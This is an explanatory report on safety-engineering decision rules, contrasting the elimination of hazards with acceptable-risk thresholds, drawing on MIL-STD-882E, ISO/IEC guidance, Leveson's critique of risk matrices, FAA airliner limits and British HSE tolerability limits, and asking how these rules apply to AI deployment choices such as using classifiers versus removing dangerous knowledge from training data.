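# Eliminating hazards first versus meeting an acceptable-risk threshold in AI deployment decisions

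## Two rules for deciding whether a design is safe enough

Safety engineers look for ways a technical system could hurt people and change the system to prevent them. An engineer, a company or a regulator must decide whether a design is safe enough to build, sell or use. Two rules are common. Under a threshold rule, a design passes if its estimated risk is at or below a level set as acceptable. Under a precedence rule, engineers rank safety measures by how well they work, with removing the danger at the top, and a design fails if its makers could have used a better measure but did not. Many safety regimes mix the two.

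The rules often agree, but they give different answers when a company could remove a danger and instead guards against it well enough to bring the risk below the acceptable level. An AI company, for example, can train a model that has a dangerous ability and put a filter in front of it, or it can try to train a model that lacks the ability.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary is older than AI and fairly settled. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. Residual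 risk is the risk left after the designer has taken protective measures.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), military standard MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard slightly differently, as a real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury, illness or damage. The word "condition" is easier to apply to software. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the Office for Product Safety & Standards, the British product-safety regulator, also counts mental, social and economic damage as harm, so an AI system that helps a fraudster would cause harm even if nobody is physically injured.

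In a workshop that degreases metal parts by dipping them in a tray of flammable solvent, the hazard is the solvent and the harm is burns to a worker. The risk depends on how often the vapour might catch fire, who is nearby when it does, and how badly the fire would hurt them.

One of the workshop's two options is to keep the solvent and add safeguards, which stop or limit harm while the hazard is still there. *Immersion and cold cleaning of engineering components*, a leaflet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, explains what that involves. Most of the proprietary solvents for this job have a flashpoint, the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite, of around 45 °C or above. If the workshop warms the bath, it should keep the liquid at least 15 °C below the flashpoint, so a solvent with a 45 °C flashpoint should go no higher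 than 30 °C. That takes a reliable thermostat and a cut-out in case the thermostat fails. The workshop also has to control the vapour and keep sparks and flames away. Somebody has to maintain all of these measures, and if one fails, the flammable solvent is still in the room.

The other way is to replace the solvent with a water-based cleaner. The US environmental regulator, EPA (2015), uses nearly the same example to illustrate the first preference of process-safety experts, saying that water may be safer than an alcohol as a solvent. In *Inherently Safer Design*, Hendershot (2004), an engineer at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, explains why replacing the solvent differs from adding safeguards. A hazard is a property of the material or of the conditions in which people use it, so eliminating it requires changing one or the other, which ventilation and alarms don't do.

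Eliminating one hazard can introduce another. Water-based cleaners, for example, can be alkaline or acidic, and so corrosive to skin and eyes. According to Hendershot, a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. His example is water-based paint, which removes the solvent's fire hazard but can grow microorganisms that solvent-based paint would not support. Saying that the workshop has eliminated the hazard therefore leaves open whether the replacement brought new ones.

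Before all of this, HSE also asked whether the parts need cleaning at all. A workshop might change its process so that they never get greasy. The number of alternatives to a design therefore depends on how broadly one describes its purpose. "Delivering a part that works" has many more substitutes than "cleaning this part with this machine".

### The rules in symbols

Write d for a design, R(d) for its estimated risk and T for the highest risk that the decision-maker will accept.

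The threshold rule is:

> Approve d if R(d) ≤ T.

In ISO/IEC's procedure for dealing with a hazard, the designer estimates the risk, checks whether it is tolerable and, if it is not, reduces it until it is. ISO/IEC define "tolerable" risk as risk that is accepted in a given context based on the current values of society, and treat "acceptable" as a synonym. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. On that definition, a design whose risk is below T is safe, and the designer does not have to reduce the risk further.

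The precedence rule, in its simplest form, is:

> Do not approve d while there is a feasible design d′ that serves the same purpose without the hazard.

A feasible design is one that works and that the maker can afford. The complete rule applies the same test at each step down the ranking, so a maker who cannot eliminate the hazard must look for a design change that reduces it before turning to alarms, and to alarms before warning signs. The best-known ranking is the order of precedence in the Department of Defense standard. The precedence rule only gives grounds for rejecting a design. It has no threshold T, so it does not rule out a very dangerous design if nobody can think of a better one.

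The combined rule closes that gap. Writing C(d) for the cost of a design:

> Approve d only if R(d) ≤ T and no feasible d′ with R(d′) < R(d) has an extra cost, C(d′) − C(d), that is reasonable for the risk it removes.

The British duty to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is the most familiar source of the second condition. Regulation 6 of *The Dangerous Substances and Explosive Atmospheres Regulations 2002* applies a version of it to the solvent tray. An employer must eliminate risk or reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, and must "by preference" do so by substitution, which means replacing the dangerous substance or process with one that eliminates or reduces the risk. If substitution is not reasonably practicable, the employer moves to a list of other measures in order of priority, which starts with keeping less of the substance and puts ventilation fourth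 and ignition sources sixth. Regulation 6 sets no numerical limit on risk, so it amounts to the second half of the combined rule with a preference for elimination added.

"Feasible" and "reasonable" are easy to confuse. Under the precedence rule, cost matters only in deciding whether an alternative is feasible. Under the combined rule, the decision-maker also weighs the cost against the amount of risk removed, so an affordable alternative can still be unreasonable if it removes too little risk for the money.

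### What the rules decide about the solvent

An example with invented numbers shows how the two rules differ. It counts only serious injuries, so severity is fixed and risk is the yearly chance that somebody suffers one. An open tray of solvent carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. Ventilation, ignition control and an alarm together stop 199 fires out of 200, which lowers the risk to 5 in a million. A water-based bath has no fire risk but carries a 1 in a million risk from corrosive splashes. The acceptable level T is 10 in a million.

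For the combined rule, the workshop also needs a test of reasonable cost. Suppose it values preventing one serious injury at £2 million and will spend up to ten times the expected loss it avoids. Changing from the ventilated tray to the water bath lowers the annual risk by 4 in a million, which avoids an expected loss of £8 a year, so any extra cost up to £80 a year is reasonable.

| Case | Threshold rule | Precedence rule | Combined rule |
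| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ventilated tray; water bath costs £50 a year more | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ventilated tray; water bath costs £5,000 a year more, which the firm can afford | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Ventilated tray; no water-based cleaner removes this grease, and no other better-ranked measure is feasible | Approve | No ground to refuse | Approve |
| Open tray; neither a water bath nor any safeguard is feasible | Refuse | No ground to refuse | Refuse |

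The ventilated tray and its risk are the same in the first three rows. The threshold rule gives the same answer each time because its only inputs are R(d) and T. The other two rules give different answers when the alternatives change.

The precedence rule is more demanding to apply than the threshold rule. An inspector can apply the threshold rule with a file on one design, but the precedence rule requires someone to find out what else the workshop could have done. HSE's *Substance substitution* sets out seven steps for this, including identifying the alternatives, considering what could happen with each, and comparing them with one another and with the current substance. A firm that never looks for a water-based cleaner will have none to report, so the rule can discourage firms from looking.

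The threshold rule is only as good as the estimate of R(d). The 5 in a million depends on safeguards that work 199 times in 200. If they work only 9 times in 10, because the fan is old or someone has propped the cover open, the risk is 100 in a million, ten times the limit, but the design is still recorded as passing. The water bath's fire risk stays the same because it never depended on a fan. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first largely for this reason. Protection built into a product tends to last, whereas experience shows that even good guards fail or get bypassed, and users may ignore instructions.

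But the precedence rule can also favour the more dangerous design. If the splash risk of the water bath were 20 in a million, the rule, applied mechanically to the fire hazard, would still reject the ventilated tray and push the workshop towards a design that is four times as dangerous overall and above T. ISO/IEC warn drafters of standards about measures against one risk that produce another intolerable one. A sensible inspector would compare the designs across all hazards together, but that requires the risk estimates that the precedence rule seemed to make unnecessary.

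ISO/IEC's guide contains both a tolerable level of risk and an order of priority for reducing any risk above that level. According to a note in the guide, some designs will pass the first evaluation and need no further reduction. Read literally, this means that a designer who starts with the open tray, at 1 in 1,000, has to consider substitution before ventilation, while a designer who draws a ventilated tray from the start does not have to consider substitution at all. The second case would be rare if designers apply inherently safe measures by instinct at the drawing stage, as the note assumes. ISO/IEC also want the tolerable level reviewed when new technology makes improvement affordable, so T should come down over time. Neither point gives the inspector a reason to refuse the ventilated tray today.

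### What an AI deployment decision is

For an AI system, the deployment decision corresponds to approving the tray. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment as releasing a system as a standalone model, an application or a service, and the decision as settling whether, how and under what conditions to do so. Public release can range from access for a selected group to access for everybody. Adding a feature to an existing product, such as letting a chatbot send email or run code, is also a deployment decision, because it changes what the system can do to people. So is giving a new model to the company's own staff. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make that choice. Running a test in which the model has live access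 to real networks or accounts is a deployment decision too, even if the company thinks of it as research. The military standard likewise counts tests, along with putting equipment into service, among the events that carry their own risk, and it requires somebody with the proper authority to accept known risks before anyone is exposed to them.

In most cases the person with that authority works for the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is, by its own description, a voluntary framework for how the company, which makes the Claude models, decides on development and deployment. It commits the company to publishing reports that explain its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance, has been able to request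 an external review of those reports. Ziosi and colleagues note that some regulatory frameworks, including the European Commission's, require developers to write down their reasons for going ahead. They also observe that in civil aviation the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas in AI the company that proposes d usually also chooses T.

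The two options for dealing with the solvent have rough counterparts in AI. Anthropic's protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These are safeguards, like the fan and the alarm, and the model may still have the dangerous knowledge. A model that never acquired that knowledge, for instance because its developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data, would be like the water-based cleaner. Ziosi and colleagues compare such filtering to inherently safe design, but warn that it is harder than it looks and seems to work for only some kinds of knowledge and behaviour.

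Suppose a developer or a government sets a maximum annual probability for some AI catastrophe, and the classifier brings the estimate below that limit. The ventilated tray passed in the same way, because its estimated risk was below a set limit. Would numeric limits for AI approve systems whose hazards their developers could have designed out?

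## The order of precedence in MIL-STD-882

MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for how its contractors deal with hazards in the aircraft, ships, weapons and software they develop. The first version dates from 1969, and the current one is revision E, from 2012, with amendments from 2023. When a contract cites the standard without naming particular tasks, only the definitions and the general requirements are binding. The order of precedence is in section 4.3, which is part of the general requirements.

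Section 4.3 describes a process with eight elements. The people running a programme document their approach to safety, identify the hazards, assess the risk of each one, identify measures that could lower it, and put the chosen measures in place. They then verify that the measures work, obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and keep managing it until the military disposes of the system. The order of precedence applies when they identify measures (the fourth element), and acceptable risk comes in when they put measures in place (the fifth) and obtain acceptance of the remaining risk (the seventh).

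### The five measures

In the fourth element of the standard, the Department of Defense requires a programme to identify possible measures against each hazard and estimate how much each would reduce the risk. The programme records the estimates in a hazard tracking system, a log open to both the contractor and the government, which lists the measures engineers identified separately from those the programme selected. The log should therefore show any way of eliminating a hazard that engineers identified and the programme rejected. This partly fixes a weakness of the precedence rule, which gives a firm no reason to look for alternatives, but the log will still contain little if engineers don't search thoroughly.

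According to section 4.3.4, "The goal should always be to eliminate the hazard if possible". The section ranks five kinds of measures from most to least effective. The examples here come from the degreasing workshop.

1. Eliminate the hazard through design selection, by choosing a design or material that removes it altogether. The water-based cleaner does this for the fire hazard.
2. Reduce the risk through design alteration. The hazard stays, but an accident becomes less likely or less severe. The workshop could use a smaller tray, or a solvent with a higher flashpoint.
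3. Add engineered features or devices, such as a cut-out that switches off the heater when the thermostat fails. An output classifier on an AI model would belong here too.
4. Provide warning devices that detect a dangerous condition and alert people to it, such as a vapour alarm.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A programme may move from the first measure to the second, or from the second to the third, if the higher one is "not feasible". It may use warning devices when engineered features are not feasible or do not lower the risk enough. It may use signs and training when the first three kinds of measure are not feasible and warning devices cannot do enough. Read strictly, the last condition would stop a workshop with a functioning cut-out from training its staff, which cannot be the intention. The ranking makes more sense as a rule about which measures a programme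 may rely on.

The standard defines 49 terms, but not "feasible". Under section 4.3.5, programmes must evaluate the cost, feasibility and effectiveness of each candidate measure, which suggests that feasibility is separate from cost and means only that the measure would work. But section 4.3.4 puts risk reduction "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". A manager who is behind schedule can therefore keep the original design by calling a redesign either infeasible or feasible but too slow.

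Most of the ranking is also advice. In military standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Programmes "shall" identify and record possible measures, but a hazard "should", "ideally", be eliminated by changing the design or material. The one caution about the lowest-ranked measures is also a recommendation. Programmes should avoid using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment as the only way to reduce the risk from a hazard rated Catastrophic or Critical, the two worst severity categories.

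### Two other rankings

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses a four-step version in her books on system safety, in which engineers first try to eliminate the hazard, then to make it less likely, then to control it if it occurs, and finally to reduce the damage. ISO/IEC's guide has three steps: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

Leveson's steps follow the course of an accident, while the Department of Defense ranks kinds of equipment and instruction. A thermostat that keeps the bath cool reduces the chance of a fire, a lid that drops over burning solvent controls the fire, and a sprinkler above the tray mitigates the damage. MIL-STD-882E classes all three as engineered features and ranks them equally. Leveson's steps separate them but include no separate step for warnings or training, which could help at any step after the first.

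A difference that matters more for this report's question is that ISO/IEC's first step covers both removing a hazard and reducing it by design. A workshop that switches to a less flammable solvent has therefore taken the same step as one that switches to water. In revision E those are separate steps, and a programme should take the second only if the first is not feasible. ISO/IEC also treat training and protective equipment as the user's contribution, which comes after the designer has finished.

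### The risk matrix and level F

A programme assesses a hazard by assigning it a severity category and a probability level. Catastrophic covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cause someone to miss working days, and Negligible ones do not. The Catastrophic category has no upper limit, so an accident that could kill one person is in the same category as one that could kill ten thousand.

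The probability levels are mostly verbal. Remote, for instance, means unlikely but possible in the life of an item. The Department of Defense prefers figures where representative data exist, and generally takes Improbable to mean less than one in a million. The two choices together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
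| A. Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Better safeguards move a potentially fatal hazard down the first column of the risk matrix from High to Serious to Medium, but no lower. It rates Medium whether its probability is one in two million or one in a billion. Only hazards of Negligible severity can rate Low.

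Level F, "Eliminated", is the bottom row of the matrix and the only one for hazards that are no longer present. Under the standard, no amount of "doctrine, training, warning, caution, or Personal Protective Equipment" can move a hazard to level F. Interlocks and other engineered features are not on that list, but they cannot achieve level F either, because the hazard is still present.

Suppose a fire at the solvent tray could leave a worker with a permanent partial disability, so its severity is Critical. With ventilation and an alarm, the chance of a serious injury was 5 in a million a year. That is too high for Improbable, so the hazard is Remote and rates Medium. If the workshop added safeguards until the chance fell below one in a million, the hazard would still rate Medium. If the workshop switched to water, the fire hazard would move to level F, Eliminated. Corrosive splashes from the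 new cleaner would then be a second hazard with its own severity and probability, and the matrix provides no way to add the two hazards or weigh one against the other, though the department warns that measures optimised for one discipline may create hazards in another.

Eliminating a hazard therefore gives it a Level F rating, which safeguards cannot do. Whether this changes any decision depends on how hazards rated Medium are handled.

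### Elimination as the goal, acceptable risk as the test

The Department of Defense defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. A system with a remaining hazard is not entirely safe under this definition, however small the risk. ISO/IEC's definition, by contrast, allows for tolerable risk. But the department also defines system safety, the engineering work itself, as aiming "to achieve acceptable risk" within limits of effectiveness, time and cost.

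The requirements also combine elimination with acceptable risk. Under section 4.3.4, the goal is to eliminate the hazard, and a programme that cannot do so should reduce the risk to "the lowest acceptable level". Under section 4.3.5, the programme selects measures "to achieve an acceptable risk level". The phrase "lowest acceptable" is odd because "lowest" suggests reducing risk beyond the acceptable level, as the British ALARP duty does, while "acceptable" suggests stopping there. The standard has no equivalent of ALARP's gross disproportion test to settle how much extra cost is too much.

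MIL-STD-882 does not set a number for acceptable risk, which it defines as whatever risk the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". An official therefore decides T, the threshold in the threshold rule, and a separate departmental instruction names the officials. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also formally agree. That representative takes part in the process for Medium risks, but the standard does not require formal agreement. A potentially fatal hazard behind very good safeguards rates Medium, so an official can accept it without the representative's formal agreement.

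If a water bath is available for £50 a year more than the ventilated tray, elimination is feasible and cheap, so the programme should switch. If it keeps the solvent anyway, the log will list a better alternative and a Medium risk. An official may still accept that risk, because section 4.3 does not require the official to refuse. In practice the standard works as a threshold rule with an official's judgement in place of a number, plus a duty to consider better measures in order and record them.

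The military has a reason to allow some hazards to remain, because explosives are meant to be dangerous and removing the hazard would mean removing the weapon. Other cases are harder. A less sensitive explosive might reduce a shell's range, and whether the safer shell still serves the same purpose is a military judgement that a ranking of measures cannot settle.

### How the wording changed

MIL-STD-882 included both hazard elimination and acceptable risk long before revision E. In revision A, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), the order of precedence begins with designing "to eliminate hazards", while one objective of the programme is that hazards be "eliminated or controlled to an acceptable level". The balance between the two ideas shifted between revision C, the Department's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), and revision D, its *Standard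 Practice for System Safety* (2000).

| | A (1977) | C (1993) | D (2000) | E (2012) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim of system safety | "optimum degree of safety" | "optimize all aspects of safety" | "acceptable mishap risk" | "acceptable risk" |
| Steps in the ranking | Four | Four | Four | Five |
| A programme may turn to procedures and training when better measures are | Impossible or inadequate | Impractical or inadequate | Impractical or inadequate | Not feasible or inadequate |
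| Relying on warnings alone for the two worst severity categories | No rule in the ranking | Forbidden without a waiver | "Avoid" | "Should be avoided" |

The last row shows the clearest loosening. In 1993 a contractor needed a specific waiver, normally from the government office buying the system, to use a written warning as its only measure against a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. The 2000 revision, which applied what its foreword calls "the tenets of acquisition reform", replaced this requirement with advice against the practice. Revision E lengthened the list of measures that programmes should not rely on alone but did not restore the waiver requirement.

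A less noticed change concerns early risk assessment. In 1977 and again in 1993, the Department of Defense reasoned that, because the priority was to eliminate hazards by design, a risk assessment based only on severity would generally be enough early in a project. Engineers were to ask how bad an accident could be and try to design out the worst ones. They could not dismiss a hazard as unlikely, because nobody had yet estimated its probability. The general requirements of revisions D and E instead call for assessing both the severity and the probability of each hazard.

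Although the revisions retreated from elimination in some respects, Revision E made it more distinct. Until 2012, the first step covered both eliminating a hazard and reducing its risk by design, as ISO/IEC's first step still does. Revision E split them and added "Eliminated" as a probability level, F. The 1977 scale had also ended with F, but there it was the lowest level of likelihood, "Impossible", meaning physically impossible. The 1993 scale stopped at E, "Improbable". The new F records that engineers removed a hazard they had previously identified.

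The 2023 amendments, known as Change 1, did not alter any of this. They were meant to make safety reviews of future weapons consider harm to civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the changes, which include a definition of civilian harm, some wording in the foreword and a new example in the list of requirements to document, but nothing on AI. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon officials, describe the same additions in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. Green said at a 2023 defence conference that the standard "currently does not contain guidance on AI/ML". The reference site AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* does state that programmes must assess AI hazards as part of the system safety process, but it cites no paragraph that specifically requires this for AI.

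An AI component therefore comes under section 4.4, on software. There the Department of Defense drops the usual probability estimate, because the chance that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Programmes instead classify software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment, and the top category is software that acts autonomously, with no opportunity for anyone to step in and prevent an accident. Control category and severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the software. If a programme skips the analysis and testing required for index 1, it records the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then either pays for the work or prepares a case for accepting a High risk.

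The department's AI training follows the same pattern. In *Workforce Development*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe a Defense Acquisition University course based on revision E with Change 1. The course includes a criticality index for AI and machine-learning functions and the associated testing tasks.

No revision F had appeared by June 2026, when GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1 as the current version. A working group has been considering replacements since 2021. According to Hales, it identified 31 non-government standards and drew up ten features that any replacement must have. These include an order of precedence and a risk assessment with formal acceptance of risk, so the group wanted to keep both ideas. Only one standard looked viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it did not require approval before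 people are exposed to a hazard. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that reviewers then found 62 gaps in the existing standard. Revision F will follow only if the working group recommends it and the Defense Standardization Council approves.

### Leveson's case against the likelihood column

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson (2019) extends the department's doubts about estimating how often software fails to the whole likelihood column, arguing that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a new system. The military usually commissions a new system because the old ones no longer suffice, so records of the old ones describe something different. Even if the design stays the same, people will use it differently over time and in other surroundings.

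Her evidence comes from applying her own method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to real defence projects and comparing the results with the official risk assessments. STPA starts from the losses that people want to avoid and works back to the actions, by people or software, that could cause them. An action can be unsafe even when every component works as specified.

One project was an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter. In the official assessment, the manufacturer, Sikorsky, rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and considered only two measures, duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objects that duplicate hardware protects against parts that wear out at random, but software does not wear out, and both copies contain the same design errors. She also thinks rigorous development helps little, because most software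 accidents come from requirements that were wrong or incomplete before anyone wrote code.

Leveson also found that the assessment looked at failures one at a time and assumed that pilots would respond correctly. A crew may survive losing either the altitude or the heading reading, but may not survive losing both in poor visibility. The assessment rated the loss of external communications, among other failures, as relatively unlikely, though a loss of communication among a Black Hawk crew, air controllers and F-15 pilots had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. She reports that STPA found realistic and relatively likely ways that every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable could happen.

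The other project was a naval vessel with a software-intensive positioning system. The navy put the vessel into service based on the official assessment and ignored the STPA results. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, causing extensive damage. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" a scenario that STPA had identified.

Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and she knows of no scientific evaluation of how accurate risk matrices are. She also developed STPA, the method that does better in the comparison, which covers only two cases. The analysts knew about the 1994 accident, so finding a similar scenario doesn't show that STPA can predict accidents. The collision is better evidence because it came after the analysis, but she doesn't describe the scenario or say how many of the others STPA listed never happened. "Relatively likely" is also a judgement of likelihood,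 which she distrusts. The cases do show that an official assessment can rate a catastrophic failure "improbable" after considering only some of its causes, but they don't show how often that happens.

Some of her objections follow from the arithmetic of the matrix alone. She cites a 2008 analysis by Anthony Cox, who found that matrices can lead to decisions worse than random ones when severe risks are rare and mild ones frequent. The military matrix can produce such a reversal. A $10 million loss with a 2-in-a-million chance of happening has an expected cost of $20 and rates Serious. A $90,000 loss that happens three times in the life of the system costs $270,000 in total but rates Medium. A buyer may want to give extra weight to very large losses, but the matrix does not show how much extra weight it gives them.

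Leveson's complaint that rare catastrophes "fall off the scale" applies less to revision E, whose matrix never rates a catastrophic hazard below Medium unless the programme eliminates it. But overconfidently rating such a hazard "improbable" still lowers it from Serious to Medium, a level that doesn't require users' formal agreement.

### Grading likelihood by the strength of controls

Leveson proposes keeping the matrix but using it to rate hazards instead of component failures, and judging likelihood by the strength of the controls available against each cause. Early in a project, when the main design choices are still open, nobody can calculate the probability of an accident, but engineers can already tell whether they could design out a cause or would have to train people to cope with it.

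One unsafe action in the Black Hawk analysis is that the crew does not press the pedals far enough to counter the twisting force of the main rotor. This could happen because the instruments are faulty, which redundant instruments would address. The instruments may also work but give too little information in poor visibility, in which case a better display would help. Or the crew may misunderstand how the flight controls will respond, which calls for better displays and training. The rating depends on which kinds of control exist for each cause.

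She offers one possible scale, on which 1 is the strongest. The right-hand column applies it to the danger that the solvent bath overheats.

| Grade | Leveson's wording | In the workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "The causal factor can be eliminated through design and high assurance." | The bath has no heater and cannot reach the flashpoint |
| 2 | "The occurrence of the causal factor can be reduced or controlled through system design" | A thermostat holds the temperature down |
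| 3 | "The causal factor can be detected and mitigated if it does occur", either "through system design or through operational procedures" | A cut-out notices the heat and switches off the heater |
| 4 | "The only potential controls involve training and procedures." | Staff learn to watch the thermometer |

Leveson's scale builds an order of precedence into the risk estimate. In the standard matrix, a team confident in its operator training can judge a lethal hazard "improbable" and get a Medium rating. On her scale, training alone gets the weakest grade, however well the team expects operators to behave. If a buyer set an acceptable level on her version of the matrix, whether a design passed would depend partly on the kind of control it used.

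Her grades apply to causes, though, while level F applies to hazards. A bath without a heater gets grade 1 for overheating, but the tray still holds flammable solvent, and a hot part dropped into it could start a fire. To come close to eliminating the hazard, a programme would need grade 1 for every cause it had identified, and it could still have missed one.

Leveson says the scale may be too simple and suggests refinements, such as grading how well a control works within each category and giving credit for combinations of controls. She used a more elaborate version in a NASA study of designs for crewed space exploration, for which there was no useful data from past missions. Experts rated the cost and difficulty of each possible measure as low, medium or high, and its effectiveness from 1 to 4. Software combined those ratings with severity to rank hundreds of designs.

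The proposal's four ordered grades are as coarse as the probability levels they replace in the matrix, and they support calculation no better. They also leave out how often a cause arises. A rare event and a daily mistake both get grade 4 if only training can address them, although the daily mistake is far more dangerous. Leveson acknowledges that the approach assumes stronger kinds of control make accidents less likely. She defends this as a better assumption than expecting old hardware failure rates to hold in new systems, or making up probabilities for everything else. That is plausible, but the paper contains no test in which the new ratings predicted accidents better than the old ones.

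## Acceptable-risk thresholds and the duty to go below them

MIL-STD-882E leaves the acceptable level of risk to an official's judgement. Regulators of airliners and industrial sites publish numerical limits, so a builder can know the limit before starting the design. A usable limit needs a unit, such as deaths per person per year, and an agreed way to show that a design meets it. In the older regulatory regimes, the company building the system rarely chooses the limit.

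### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies section 25.1309 of its regulations to nearly every system on a large airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can comply. Manufacturers list the aircraft's failure conditions, the states that one or more faults could put it in, and grade each by severity. The more severe the condition, the rarer it must be.

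| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

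"Extremely improbable" is also defined in words, as a condition not expected to occur in the whole service life of all aircraft of that type.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The aim is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. Assuming a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that total. Because the limit applies to each condition separately, a more complicated aircraft with 200 such conditions could meet every limit and have twice the total risk from system failures.

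Manufacturers cannot test for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, because a single aircraft would need more than 110,000 years of continuous flying to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft has two independent flight computers that each fail about once in 30,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 1 in 900 million. This is slightly above the limit, but the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of it. Service records can support a figure like 1 in 30,000, but the calculation also assumes that the two failures are independent. A fire or the failure of a shared power supply could disable both computers at once, so the FAA wants manufacturers to give special attention to events that could damage more than one channel.

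The regulation also requires engineers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer cannot justify relying on one part alone by arguing that it fails only once in 10 billion hours. The FAA allows exceptions where the failure is dangerous only in conditions that are extremely remote, or where the failure is physically too implausible to expect.

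This rule requires manufacturers to add a second line of defence, but not to remove the hazard. The regulation comes closer to a precedence rule for latent failures, which are faults that nobody has noticed. If a backup pump has silently stopped working, for example, one more failure may cause an accident. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures to the extent practical, and only then can they use the FAA's criteria for accepting the rest.

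The FAA does not use probabilities for some equipment. For cabin safety equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that it could not define suitable scenarios. For certain brake failures, it relies on a separate rule that no single failure may more than double the aircraft's stopping distance. Even where probability thresholds do apply, meeting them is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

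Calculations based on part failures also miss design mistakes, as Leveson argued about the Black Hawk. For highly integrated electronics and software, the FAA therefore also looks at how the manufacturer developed and checked the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident to a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the accidents to the requirements themselves, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not deal with a single faulty sensor. A probability limit applies only to the hazards that have been listed, so it cannot catch one that was left out.

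### The British limits

HSE published Britain's best-known risk limits in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended the approach to other industries. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions and measures risk as one person's chance of being killed in a year, usually for a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard.

HSE generally considers a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, unacceptable whatever the benefits. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Unlike ISO/IEC, HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". A tolerable risk is one that society will live with to gain some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling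 it properly.

HSE calls these numbers guidelines and applies them with some flexibility. The nuclear tolerability document on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says that limits may differ between industries because people accept some hazards more readily than others, but that the need to state the limits is the same everywhere.

The upper limits rarely affect anyone. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,400 construction workers died in accidents at work, a risk about a twentieth of the limit. Most of the pressure to improve therefore comes from the other requirements.

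HSE expects firms to follow recognised good practice whatever their own risk estimates are. If good practice is to guard a machine's moving parts, a firm must fit the guard, even if it calculates that using the machine for ten minutes a week adds almost nothing to a worker's annual risk.

HSE also proposes a separate limit for large accidents. At a major industrial site, an accident killing 50 or more people should be intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Limits on individual risk can miss such accidents. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 50 of the 50,000 people nearby. Each resident's risk is only 1 in 4 million a year, which is broadly acceptable, but the plant exceeds the limit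 for large accidents.

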